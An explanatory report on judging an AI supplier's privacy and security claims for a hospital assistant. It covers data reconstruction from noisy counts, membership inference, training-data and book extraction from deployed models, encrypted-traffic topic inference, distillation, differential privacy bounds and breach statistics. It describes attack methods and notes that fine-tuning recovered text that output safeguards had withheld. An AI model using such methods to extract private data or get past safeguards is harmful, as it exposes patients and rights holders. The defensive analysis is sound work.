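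The hospital could add a small random error to each answer. In 2003, the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that small errors do not protect the data if the attacker can ask enough questions. Suppose each of 1,000 patients has one yes-or-no secret. The attacker can ask for the number of yeses in any group, and every answer is within 5 of the truth.

1. The attacker considers every possible list of 1,000 yeses and noes, and discards any list whose count for some group is more than 5 away from the hospital's answer. The true list always survives.
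2. Take any surviving list and look only at the patients it wrongly marks "yes". The true count for this group is 0, so the hospital's answer was at most 5. The surviving list's count is within 5 of that answer, so there are at most 10 such patients.
3. The same reasoning limits the wrong noes to 10. The attacker therefore has the right answer for at least 980 of the 1,000 patients.

Nobody could ask about every possible group, but Dinur and Nissim also found an attack that needs only a manageable number of random questions. It recovers nearly all the secrets if the errors are well below the square root of the number of patients, which is about 32 here. To prevent this, the hospital has to add a lot of noise or limit how many answers it gives.

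### What attackers can learn from a model

A model trained on discharge letters draws on confidential records when it answers questions. Researchers distinguish five main attacks, not counting cases where an assistant fetches a record that the user is not allowed to see.

| Attack | What the attacker has | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | A full record, and the model's probabilities or answers for it | Whether the record was in the training data |
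| Attribute inference | Part of a record, and the model's answers about it | The missing part, such as a diagnosis |
| Model inversion | The model's outputs for a person or category, often with confidence scores | An approximate input, such as a face from a face-recognition model |
| Training-data extraction | The ability to send prompts and read the replies | Passages from the training data |
| Model extraction | Answers to a large number of chosen questions | A copy of the model's weights or behaviour |

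Attribute inference is hard to prevent because it can succeed without any leak. If a model has learned that doctors usually prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder, anyone who knows that a neighbour takes lithium can guess the diagnosis. The guess is just as likely to be right if the neighbour's records were never in the training data.

### Guessing topics from encrypted traffic

Attackers can also learn about users without sending the model any questions. Many assistants stream an answer a few letters or words at a time. Encryption hides the words but adds a constant amount to each chunk's length, so anyone watching the network, such as an internet provider or someone on the same wifi, can see how the chunks vary in length and when each was sent.

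In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether this series reveals the topic of a question. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal. They sent each version 100 times to 28 commercial models, along with 11,716 unrelated questions, and trained classifiers on the encrypted traffic. For 17 of the models, the best classifier scored above 97% on a measure that combines the share of target conversations it found with the share of its alarms that were correct.

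Real traffic would contain far fewer conversations on the chosen topic. McDonald and Bar Or project that with 10,000 ordinary conversations for each target, an attacker could still find a fifth of the targets on 17 models without a false alarm, though they advise caution about these projections. The sample of 11,716 unrelated questions is too small to establish this. Even if a classifier raised no false alarms on any of them, its true rate could plausibly be as high as 1 in 3,900, or two to three for every 10,000 ordinary conversations.

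McDonald and Bar Or tried three defences: adding random padding to each chunk, sending several tokens together, and injecting fake packets. On GPT-4o mini, which was unusually hard to protect, each defence lowered the classifier's score by only three to five points, from about 98%. Sending at least five tokens together removed most of the risk for most of the other models they tested it on. OpenAI and Microsoft have since added random padding, and McDonald and Bar Or think attacks using current techniques are probably no longer a practical risk.

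The hospital could avoid most of the problem by sending each answer in one piece, which would leave only its length and timing visible. Staff would wait longer to see any text.

### Membership inference as a statistical test

A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss on a text measures how badly it predicted that text. If the model gave probability *p* to the token that actually came next, the loss for that token is −log *p*, and the loss for the text is the average over its tokens. Models tend to have a lower loss on text they trained on. But they also have a low loss on stock phrases such as "discharged home in a stable condition", so a low loss alone is weak evidence that a text was in the training data.

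Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, used a method that corrects for this:

1. Train many reference models of the same design as the target, each on a random half of a large pool of texts. About half of them will have trained on any given text.
2. Measure every reference model's loss on the text in question. This gives one range of losses for models that trained on it and another for models that did not.
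3. Measure the target model's loss on the same text.
4. If that loss fits the first range much better than the second, conclude that the target trained on the text.

The attacker must choose how much better the fit has to be before the test flags a text as training data. A more lenient threshold raises both the true-positive rate (the share of training texts correctly flagged) and the false-positive rate (the share of other texts wrongly flagged).

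The false-positive rate matters most when members are rare. Suppose the supplier had used letters from an HIV clinic, and an attacker tests 100,000 people, of whom 100 were patients there. With a true-positive rate of 50% and a false-positive rate of 1%, the test flags 50 patients and 999 other people, so a flagged person probably wasn't a patient. With rates of 10% and 0.01%, it flags only ten patients but also only about ten others, so a flagged person has about a 50% chance of having been a patient.

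Average accuracy hides this difference. A test that flags 2% of members and nobody else is right 51% of the time on an equal mix of members and non-members. That is close to chance, even though everyone it flags was in the training data.

### How well the tests work on language models

Researchers often summarise a test by its AUC, the chance that it gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member. Guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test has an AUC of 1.

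Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models with up to a billion weights. When they trained in the usual way, with one pass through an amount of text suited to the model's size, the attack's AUC never reached 0.7, and for the largest model it was 0.553. Repetition made the attack stronger. Training a small model twice on half the text, instead of once on all of it, raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744.

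Hayes and colleagues trained 128 reference copies for their small models, but an attacker could not afford to do the same for a leading model. Membership inference therefore seems to be a limited threat to the web text used to pretrain large models, although nobody has run such a strong test on the largest ones.

Fine-tuned models are much more exposed, because developers often train them several times on a small set of documents. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) describes an attack that needs no extra training. The attack compares the fine-tuned model's probabilities with the original model's, but only where the fine-tuned model's top guess is wrong. If fine-tuning still made the correct token more likely there, the text was probably in the training set.

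At a false-positive rate of 1%, this test identified 66.3% of the training texts when GPT-2, a small model from 2019, was trained on encyclopedia articles. The best earlier method identified 17.5%. When Llama 2 with 7 billion weights was trained on news, this test identified 46.7%.

The test's success depends heavily on how the developer fine-tunes the model. On another set of news articles, the test identified 99.0% of members when Ilić and colleagues updated all of Llama 2's weights, and 17.6% when they used LoRA, a technique that needs less computing power and trains a small set of added weights. The hospital's supplier could have greatly reduced this risk by using LoRA, but the hospital's inventory would not show whether it did.

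An attacker normally needs the text being tested to run a membership inference test, and someone who already has it may have little more to learn. Hayes and colleagues found no link between success on these tests and a model reproducing its training data, although auditors often treat the first as a warning of the second. Of the 1,000 texts that their test flagged most strongly in one model, 713 were in its training data, but an attacker would have needed about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of extracting even the easiest of them. A good result on a membership test is therefore weak evidence about extraction, and vice versa.

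### Long passages recovered from deployed models

*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to recover books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. The attempts recovered, almost word for word, 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Gemini and Grok produced the text without any attempt to get around their safeguards.

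This was an extreme case. Ahmed and colleagues tried eleven books still in copyright, and most experiments recovered 10% or less. They used different settings for each model, so the percentages can't be used to rank the companies' defences.

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) recovered up to 85–90% of some books from fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1. This counts every match of at least five words, pooled over 100 attempts per excerpt. In their main experiment, about three quarters of the matched text was in runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6% was in runs of 50 or more. But long runs covered 68.9% of the children's novel *Coraline*, and the longest single passage in the study exceeded 460 words.

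Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o had reproduced about 7% of the books by the same measure, with no run longer than 26 words. The safeguards had kept the text out of the answers, but it was still in the weights. Any supplier that lists "output filtering" may therefore still expose such text if it lets customers fine-tune its models.

Famous books probably appear many times in training data, whereas a discharge letter may appear once. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, measured how much repetition matters. They added 800 email addresses and phone numbers to a fine-tuning set, repeating each between one and 50 times, then prompted four models with the words that came just before each item. Two models reproduced at least half of the items that appeared ten times. The third did so only at 50 repeats, and the fourth never did. All four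 were small, with one or two billion weights.

By this measure, the patients at most risk would be those with long illnesses, whose names and phone numbers appear in many letters. Removing duplicate letters before training is an easy partial defence, but it does not help if a patient's phone number appears in twenty different letters.

### Differential privacy and its bound

Differential privacy limits what an attacker can learn about any one record, whatever method the attacker uses. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, give the standard definition. Let M be a process with some randomness in it, such as a training run that produces a model. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

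Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Adding or removing one letter can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, with a small extra allowance δ. An ε of 0 would mean that the letter made no difference, and an ε of 1 allows a factor of *e*, or about 2.7.

The allowance δ has to be tiny. A program that publishes one of 10,000 letters at random satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/10,000, even though it exposes one patient completely every time it runs.

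Developers usually achieve differential privacy by changing the training procedure. In ordinary training, software calculates how each example should change the model's weights and applies the combined change. In the private version, the software first shrinks any example's contribution that exceeds a fixed size, a step called clipping, and then adds random noise to the total. The noise hides what any single example contributes while still letting the model learn patterns that thousands of examples share.

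The definition leads directly to a limit on membership inference, which *That which we call private* (2019) states in this form:

1. Let S be the set of trained models for which the attacker's test gives the verdict "member".
2. Let D contain the letter. Then Pr[M(D) ∈ S] is the chance of a correct "member" verdict, which is the true-positive rate.
3. Let D′ be the same dataset without the letter. Then Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] is the chance of a wrong "member" verdict, which is the false-positive rate.
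4. Put both into the definition: true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ.

The argument holds regardless of the attacker's computing power or outside knowledge. Kairouz and colleagues prove a second limit by swapping D and D′, and this limit is lower when the first would exceed 100%. The table uses whichever is lower and ignores δ.

| ε | e^ε | Most members a test can find at 1% false positives | At 0.1% false positives |
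|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% | 0.11% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 7.4% | 0.74% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% | 14.8% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

Under differential privacy with ε = 1, a test that wrongly flags 1% of non-members can identify at most 2.7% of members. Ilić and colleagues identified 66.3% without differential privacy. With ε = 8, which researchers often use, the guarantee is practically useless at this false-positive rate.

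Training with ε = 8 can still help in practice. In *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with a billion weights in several ways and attacked each version. Without differential privacy, the strongest attack had an average AUC of 0.98 on text unlike the model's original training data and 1.00 on similar text. With ε = 8, the averages fell to 0.73 and 0.78. Noor and colleagues used ε = 5 and extracted no email addresses or phone numbers from any of their four models. Clipping without noise only delayed extraction, so the noise seems necessary.

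In Marek and colleagues' results at ε = 0.1, the test's AUC averaged 0.61 and 0.64, although the two limits together imply a maximum of about 0.53. Some of the test's success must therefore come from something the guarantee does not cover. The members and non-members may have differed in other ways, or choosing the best attack settings afterwards may have inflated the scores. Some of the text was already in the original training data, which may have contributed. The true leakage at ε = 8 may also be lower than reported.

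Another form of guarantee sounds stricter than it is. A supplier might promise that no test's true-positive rate can exceed its false-positive rate by more than ten percentage points. *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD* (2026) points out that this guarantees little when false positives are rare. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it permits a true-positive rate of 10.1%. A finer analysis of the same training runs gives a limit of 0.92%, so the supplier would do better to report that limit.

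Privacy also weakens with each release. Kairouz and colleagues start from the simple rule that *k* releases with a guarantee of ε each have a combined guarantee of *k* × ε. If the supplier retrains the model on the same letters every quarter with ε = 1, the guarantee after a year is ε = 4, and the cap on an attack's true positive rate at 1% false positives rises from 2.7% to 55%. They also derive the exact rate of loss, which is slower over many releases if δ can grow a little. An entry that gives ε for a single model doesn't include the privacy lost through earlier releases.

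### One letter or one patient?

The guarantee protects whatever the developer counts as one record. If each letter is a record and a patient has twelve letters, removing the patient means removing twelve records, each of which can contribute a factor of e^ε. For ε = 1, the total factor can reach e^12, or about 163,000, so the guarantee no longer usefully protects the patient. Noor and colleagues' guarantee likewise covers single examples, so the zero they found at 50 repeats is an experimental result that does not follow from it.

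*How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to producing artificial data with differential privacy, reports that most papers on artificial text do not specify the unit of data they protect, which suggests that they protect single examples. A developer can instead protect each person's data as a whole by keeping only one document per person, or by accounting for several in the privacy calculation. Even this can fail when one person's secret appears in another person's documents. For example, a letter about a patient's husband may mention her HIV status, which would remain in the data even if all her own letters were removed.

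Google's VaultGemma, which has a billion weights, is the best-known language model trained with differential privacy from the start. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports a guarantee with ε of at most 2 and δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. This guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, and repeated copies count as separate sequences. Some documents may appear up to seven times, which would raise their limit to at least ε = 14. The VaultGemma team tested about a million samples of training text and detected no memorisation, whereas every earlier Gemma model they tested had memorised some.

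The guarantee covers only the stage of training in which the developer applied it. If the hospital's supplier fine-tuned VaultGemma on discharge letters without differential privacy, the guarantee would not cover the letters. If it fine-tuned an ordinary model with differential privacy, the guarantee would cover the letters but not any personal data in the web text on which the model was first trained.

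### The cost in accuracy

On a test of general knowledge, the privately trained model VaultGemma answered 11.2% of questions correctly, while Gemma 3, an ordinary model of the same size, answered 39.8%. On easy school science questions, VaultGemma scored 51.8% and Gemma 3 scored 71.3%. Newer training methods may account for part of the gap, but the VaultGemma team estimates that private training is roughly five years behind ordinary training.

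Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) studied a drawback more worrying for a hospital, the loss of factual accuracy, in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*. They fine-tuned a model with 6 billion weights on Wikipedia articles it had never seen, asked it to write about the same subjects, and checked each factual claim. For articles about AI, the share of supported claims was 37.7% after ordinary training, and 33.8% and 31.6% after differentially private training with ε = 16 and ε = 8. The model scored 32.9% before fine-tuning, so the version with ε = 8 had apparently learned nothing useful from the articles. For science articles the loss was smaller, from 56.1% to 53.5%.

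The private models replaced facts they had failed to learn with made-up ones. In the hospital, these could include a wrong dose. Human reviewers checked a smaller sample and also found more unsupported claims after private training.

Some of this loss is unavoidable. Differential privacy is supposed to hide any fact that appears in only one letter, whether it is a patient's diagnosis or a useful observation about a rare disease. Ramesh and colleagues found that a fact had to recur several times before a model trained with differential privacy learned it. A hospital that wants the assistant to recall individual cases would do better to keep the records out of training and have the assistant fetch them using the asker's permissions.

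### Can anyone check the value of ε?

An outsider can't determine ε by inspecting a finished model, but auditors can attack the model and use the results to calculate a minimum value for ε, as *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) explains. If an attack identifies 20% of the training records and wrongly flags 1% of other records, then e^ε must be at least 20, ignoring δ, so ε must be at least about 3. That result would disprove a supplier's claim that ε = 1, provided the test used enough records to rule out luck.

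A failed attack does not confirm a claim that ε is low. In Marek and colleagues' experiments at ε = 8, the strongest test reached an AUC of 0.73 on the unfamiliar text, but a weaker one averaged 0.51, barely better than guessing. An auditor who used only the weaker test would have reported almost no leakage. To confirm a low ε, someone has to check the training code, the noise and the calculation.

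Differential privacy cannot guarantee that no one in a database will be re-identified, because even ε = 0.1 leaves an attacker slightly better off than guessing. NIST gives the example of a vendor who promises that its software makes re-identification impossible. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025), NIST's guide for people who judge such claims, sets out the factors to consider and common mistakes in putting the mathematics into practice.

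### Anonymisation, filters and other common entries

A supplier that writes "protection against inference" may mean something much simpler than differential privacy, such as anonymisation. Removing phone numbers from the letters stops the model from learning them, if the software finds them all. Removing names is less effective, because a letter about a 43-year-old bus driver with a rare disease may still identify the patient. Ramesh and colleagues, citing three earlier studies, write that simple anonymisation does not protect people well enough.

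Less detailed outputs help against some attacks. Ilić and colleagues' method needs the model's probability for each token, so it doesn't work on an assistant that returns only text. But Ahmed and colleagues recovered most of a novel from text output alone. The supplier's staff, and anyone who obtains a copy of the weights, can also see the probabilities even if the hospital's screen shows only text.

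Filters on answers can catch exact copies of listed text, and they lowered some of the results that Liu and colleagues obtained from Gemini. They are much less likely to detect a paraphrased diagnosis. A filter that compares answers with the hospital's discharge letters also needs access to those letters, which creates another store to protect.

Rate limits do almost nothing against a test that needs one query per letter. They are more useful against attacks that need thousands of attempts, such as reconstructing a database from counts or extracting a text that the model rarely produces. Contract terms give the supplier grounds to close an account and go to court if it notices the breach and can identify the customer, but they do not stop any attack directly.

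### Copying a model by asking it questions

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. Developers routinely do this to make smaller versions of their own models, but a competitor can use it to copy someone else's. This doesn't require access to the stored weights, so encryption and locked servers don't prevent it.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of copying abilities from its model Claude. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The main targets were coding, reasoning and tool use.

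Anthropic based its attributions on internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, reports from other companies. It did not publish the underlying data, so outsiders have to take much of this account on trust, even though the company uses the case to argue for limits on chip exports.

The totals average about 670 exchanges per account. Under a daily limit of 100 exchanges per account, the 24,000 accounts could have finished in a week. To make the copying take a year, Anthropic would have had to allow each account fewer than two exchanges a day, which no paying customer would accept. Closing accounts also had little effect, because the operators replaced them. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with other customers' requests.

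Patterns across accounts exposed the campaigns: shared payment methods, synchronised timing, and huge numbers of similar prompts aimed at a few abilities. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Anthropic has since built tools to detect coordinated accounts, tightened identity checks for some types of customer, and begun sharing technical indicators with other companies. It is also working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers.

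A rate limit works much better when accounts are hard to get. If the hospital gives accounts only to its 250 clinical staff and allows each 100 questions a day, a competitor who bribes one nurse would need about four years to match even DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges. But this restricts only access through the hospital. If the supplier sells the same model to anyone with a credit card, the competitor will buy access from the supplier instead.

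No one has a guarantee against distillation comparable to the bound on membership inference. A useful answer is also a useful training example, so a supplier that sells a model's answers also gives customers data they can use to copy it.

### What each entry can support

| Entry | What it can support | Details needed to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy in training | A guarantee for each protected unit, if ε is low | ε and δ, the unit, the stage of training, the number of releases, and who checked the code |
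| Noise in published counts | A guarantee if the noise satisfies differential privacy; otherwise a higher cost | ε and δ over all answers, or the size of the errors and the number of questions allowed |
| Anonymisation and removal of duplicates | Removal of whatever the software finds | What it removes, and how much a human check of a sample found it had missed |
| Text-only output | A block on attacks that need probabilities | What each interface returns, including the supplier's |
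| Output filters | A higher cost for word-for-word extraction | What the filter compares answers with, and the results of an attack test |
| Padding or grouping of network traffic | A higher cost for guessing topics | The settings, and a classifier's score with and without them |
| Rate limits | A higher cost for attacks that need many questions | Limits per person and organisation, and how someone gets an account |
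| Contract terms | Grounds for action after a breach | Who is bound, and how the supplier would notice |

Only the first two rows can carry a mathematical guarantee, and the first depends on choices the hospital's supplier made before the sale. If the supplier used differential privacy, the hospital can ask for the figures. Otherwise, the hospital has no basis for a general claim of "protection against third-party inference". It could instead write that the assistant returns only text, that each of 250 named staff may ask 100 questions a day, and that nobody has tested whether patient data can be extracted from the model. A tester with a staff account could confirm the first two points in an afternoon.

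## Do organisations with more listed controls suffer fewer breaches?

Organisations that list more controls do not reliably suffer fewer breaches. In ordinary IT, companies that patch quickly and shut off what they don't need seem to have fewer. But in a study of more than 5,000 US hospitals, those with more security products had more breaches. For AI systems, the best-known figures come from IBM's surveys, which cover only organisations that had already suffered a breach of some kind.

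### What insurance claims show

In *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, Woods and Seymour (2024) reviewed 18 studies that relate security controls to real incidents. They excluded laboratory work and studies of purely technical results, such as whether an antivirus program recognises a particular virus. They extracted 128 variables, each with a figure for its relationship to incidents or losses. The studies measured different things, so Woods and Seymour could not combine the figures. Instead, they looked for controls that ranked near the top in several studies.

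Reducing the "attack surface" (everything an attacker can reach) came first, and fast patching second. Much of this evidence comes from insurers and brokers, who can match a company's security to its claims. The broker Marsh, for example, compared companies' answers about eleven controls with their insurance claims. The table shows how many times as likely a company was to make a claim if it answered "no" about a control instead of "yes".

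| Control | Claim likelihood without it, relative to with it |
|---|---|
| Hardening (closing or locking down features that attackers could use) | 5.58 |
| Privileged access management (limits on administrator accounts) | 2.92 |
| Monitoring of laptops, servers and other devices | 2.23 |
| Security training | 1.76 |
| Email filtering | 1.56 |
| Multi-factor login | 1.44 |

The hospital's inventory has entries related to two of these rows, access control and staff training. Woods and Seymour report no results for integrity checks on training data or protection against inference attacks, so this evidence does not cover lines 3 and 4.

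Marsh tested each control separately, but a company that hardens its systems probably does many other things well, so it is hard to isolate the effect of hardening. In another result from the review, 69% of organisations hit by ransomware that had multi-factor login paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. Multi-factor login does not restore locked files, so the difference is probably because organisations that use it are better run in general and have better ways to recover.

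Size can distort the comparison in the other direction, making controls appear to cause breaches if the analysis doesn't adjust for it. A large company probably has a longer list of controls than a small one, and it also has more for attackers to find. In a study of web hosting companies, the number of internet addresses and domains a company managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of its network, and adding dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%.

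### One control, two very different results

Multi-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone, was the weakest of Marsh's eleven controls. But a Microsoft study of individual accounts found that it cut the risk of compromise by 99%.

Both results could be right. Suppose the invented hospital has 3,000 staff accounts, each with a 0.1% chance per year of being taken over by an attacker. The hospital then has about a 95% chance of losing at least one account in a year. If multi-factor login covers every account and cuts each one's risk by 99%, that chance falls to 3%. If the hospital exempts 150 accounts, perhaps because some older equipment can't handle the second step, the chance is 16%. Those 150 accounts, 5% of the total, carry 84% of the remaining risk. The chance would be higher still if an attacker looked for exempt accounts. The hospital could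 list "multi-factor login" whether or not it exempted any accounts.

Woods and Seymour suggest inconsistent roll-out as one explanation for the gap. Another is that Marsh's clients may be large organisations that face more capable attackers. In a study of Google accounts, login prompts sent to a device stopped 94% of attacks that began with phishing but only 76% of targeted attacks. Microsoft and Google were also testing their own products, and companies are less likely to publish results that make their products look bad.

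From this and the patching results, Woods and Seymour conclude that how an organisation implements a control seems to matter more than whether it has the control. "Patch management" on a list could mean fixing serious flaws within a week or within a year. The insurer Coalition found that companies with even one unresolved critical flaw were 33% more likely to make a claim, and those running software no longer supported by its maker were 3.69 times as likely. Coalition also found that companies with exposed devices from one supplier of virtual private networks, which give staff remote access, were three times as likely to claim, but a list entry for "virtual private network" would not identify the supplier.

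Lists still have some value, because Marsh's strongest result came from a yes-or-no question about hardening, the kind of information a list contains. But the question was so general that a company cannot tell from the result which steps to take.

Woods and Seymour's evidence doesn't fully support their further claim that laws requiring specific controls are unlikely to reduce risk. Few of the 18 studies were designed to test cause and effect, and none was a randomised trial. Researchers have also tended to study what they can see from outside, such as web and mail servers, so they have studied internal controls like access rights much less. Eleven of the studies came from industry and often gave few details of the method, but Woods and Seymour find it reassuring that the results favour routine maintenance over products that someone could sell.

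### Counting security products at hospitals

Angst and colleagues come closest to testing whether a longer list helps. They measured what they call "IT security investment" by counting the security technologies each hospital used, from a set that included firewalls, antivirus software, encryption, intrusion detection and fingerprint scanners. Each technology counts as one, so an iris scanner counts as much as a firewall. They had data on about 80% of US hospitals from 2005 to 2013 and identified 938 breaches, mostly from a public website that collects breach announcements.

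Researchers expected hospitals with more security technologies to have fewer breaches, but found the opposite. In their model, each additional technology was associated with about 40% higher odds of a breach in 2005, and the association grew slightly stronger over time.

Their explanation is that some hospitals are symbolic adopters, with security measures that are mostly for show. They could not observe this directly, so they inferred it in four steps:

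1. They recorded whether each hospital had a breach in each of the nine years.
2. They assumed that the hospitals were a mixture of two hidden groups, each with its own trend in breaches, and had software find the two trends that best fitted the data.
3. The software gave each hospital a probability of belonging to each group.
4. They checked whether a hospital's characteristics predicted its group. Theory suggested that hospitals would be more likely to adopt symbolically if they were older, smaller, for-profit or religious, belonged to a small hospital chain, or were slow to take up new technology. All six characteristics predicted membership of the group whose breaches rose steeply, so they labelled this group symbolic. A seventh prediction, about teaching hospitals, turned out to be the wrong way round.

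In the symbolic group, hospitals with more security technologies became more likely to have breaches over the years. In the substantive group, hospitals with more technologies started with more breaches, and the trend was roughly flat after 2006. These results are weaker than Angst and colleagues' summary that security investment prevents breaches only among substantive adopters, because even in that group extra technologies were not followed by a fall in breaches.

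The groups may not really differ in how they adopt security. The software formed them from the hospitals' breach records, so one group would be expected to have a worse record. The link to age, size and ownership is independent evidence, but it has other explanations, such as old, small hospitals having outdated computers and little money for security staff, however sincerely they use what they have.

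The symbolic group also seems to be very small. By 2013, its modelled chance of a breach was about 38 percentage points higher than the other group's, but only 121 of the 5,882 hospitals had a recorded breach that year. If the model's predictions roughly match that total, the symbolic group included at most about 320 hospitals, or 5%. Such a small group may consist mostly of hospitals that happened to have breaches late in the period.

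The way Angst and colleagues counted breaches adds to the problem. When a hospital chain had a breach, they recorded one for every hospital in the chain, because most chains share a patient index. The 938 recorded breaches therefore come from fewer than 938 separate incidents. This may be why the yearly total jumped from 9 in 2005 to 202 in 2006 and fell to 37 in 2007. Counting this way could also make traits that a chain's hospitals share, such as being for-profit, look like causes of breaches.

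The surprising overall result may also have simpler causes. Angst and colleagues used hospital size to predict which group a hospital belonged to, but apparently did not adjust for it when they related technologies to breaches. Large hospitals may just have more of both. Hospitals with better monitoring may also discover more of their breaches, and the paper cites an estimate that only one in ten is discovered. Angst and colleagues suggest that publicity about new security products may attract hackers. To check whether breaches were prompting hospitals to buy more security, they compared technologies in one year with breaches in another, and the results barely changed.

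The study is good evidence that counting products is a poor way to predict breaches, but much weaker evidence that symbolic adoption is the reason.

### Cyber Essentials and other checklists

Cyber Essentials is a British government scheme that sets out basic security steps, and companies need it to win certain government contracts. Its supporters can cite a 2019 study by Such and colleagues, which Woods and Seymour describe. Such and colleagues invented four companies with computer networks and drew 200 known software flaws at random from a list of ten thousand. Of these, 137 could have affected at least one of the companies, and the scheme's controls fully or partly mitigated all but two of the 137 (98.5%).

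The 98.5% figure is the share of the 137 flaws that the scheme mitigated at least partly, not the share of attacks it would stop. Such and colleagues also assumed that companies install patches promptly, which many do not. And attackers do not choose flaws at random. Only about 5% of known flaws are ever exploited, which would be about seven of the 137. The scheme would have mitigated all seven if neither of the two unmitigated flaws was among them, but only five, or 71%, if both were. The study's results cannot show which of these is true.

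Woods and Seymour report no field results for companies certified under Cyber Essentials. The closest is a survey by Gandal and colleagues, who asked companies in Israel which controls they had and whether they had suffered an attack in the past year. Six easy measures were associated with a fall in the share of victims from 80% to 42%. These were strong passwords, up-to-date systems, two-factor login, monitoring of devices, no unsupported software, and encryption. This result is the strongest support for the baseline view, that a list is a useful minimum, and it fits the Marsh figures. It concerns a short list of basic measures, whereas Angst and colleagues counted anything from antivirus software to iris scanners.

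However, the companies themselves reported both their controls and the attacks, and may have been wrong about either. A company that doesn't monitor its devices may not know that it was attacked, which would make the six measures look less useful than they are. The measures could also look more useful than they are if well-run companies tend to adopt them and suffer fewer attacks for other reasons.

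Expert opinion does not settle the question. Axon, Erola and colleagues (2021), in *Practitioners' Views on Cybersecurity Control Adoption and Effectiveness*, surveyed 30 security practitioners about a well-known list of 20 controls. Most rated every control effective or very effective. When asked to pick the best three, they disagreed widely, and no control got more than seven votes. They also tended, weakly, to give higher ratings to controls they thought organisations rarely used. Axon and colleagues suggest that people may expect more from a control when they have had less chance to see it fail.

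### IBM's surveys of AI breaches

In IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), 13% of organisations reported a security incident involving an AI model or application that led to a breach. Of these, 97% said they lacked proper AI access controls. In IBM's *AI-powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), about one in five organisations had an AI-related breach, and 92% of those lacked proper AI access controls.

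To judge from this figure whether access controls prevent breaches, a reader needs to know what share of comparable organisations without an AI breach also lacked them. If that share were 92%, for example, the figure would not show whether the controls work.

IBM's 2026 survey contains a number that comes close. Only 40% of organisations reported using access controls on AI models and data. It matters whom this covers, and ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) specifies that it is all the breached organisations in the study. That includes the ones with AI breaches, so they have to be taken out:

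1. The study covered 602 organisations. About 21% of them, or 126, had an AI-related breach.
2. Of those 126, 92% lacked proper AI access controls, so about 116 lacked them and 10 had them.
3. Of all 602, 40% used access controls on AI, which is about 241.
4. Subtracting the 10 leaves 231 of the other 476 organisations, or 49%.

On these figures, 8% of organisations with an AI breach had access controls, compared with 49% of those without a breach. Of the organisations with access controls, 4% had an AI breach, compared with 32% of those without the controls. This comparison is much more interesting than the 92% alone, and the difference is in the direction IBM suggests.

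However, it depends on treating two different questions as one. The 40% is for organisations that used any access controls on AI. The 92% is for those without "proper" controls, which ComplexDiscovery explains as role-based access and multi-factor login on the models themselves. Some of the 40% may have had weaker controls than these. The table shows how much this matters.

| Share of all 602 assumed to have proper controls | AI breach rate with them | AI breach rate without them |
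|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4% | 32% |
| 20% | 8% | 24% |
| 8% | 21% | 21% |

If only a fifth of the organisations had proper controls, the difference would shrink from a factor of eight to a factor of three, and if 8% had them, it would disappear. The true share is probably well above 8%, but the published figures don't include it.

IBM also described the 97% inconsistently in 2025. In its full report, it wrote that they lacked "proper" controls, while in its press release, IBM (2025) described them as "not having AI access controls in place". An organisation with weak controls would fit only the first description. The 97% is about 76 of 78 organisations, and the fall to 92% a year later does not prove progress, because IBM studies a different sample each year. A comparison figure for 2025 exists only for India, where 37% of organisations had AI access controls, according to Security Today's *India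 records highest average cost of a data breach* (2025). India made up 9% of the sample, so the 37% is about 20 organisations.

### Why the comparison is still not enough

The most serious problem with the IBM figures is hindsight. Suppose an interviewer had asked the hospital whether it had proper AI access controls before anything went wrong. Staff would probably have pointed to line 1 of the inventory and said yes. If the assistant then showed psychiatric notes to a nurse and the interviewer asked again, the same staff would probably say the controls had not been proper, even though the controls were the same. Hindsight alone could push the figure among organisations with AI breaches above 90%.

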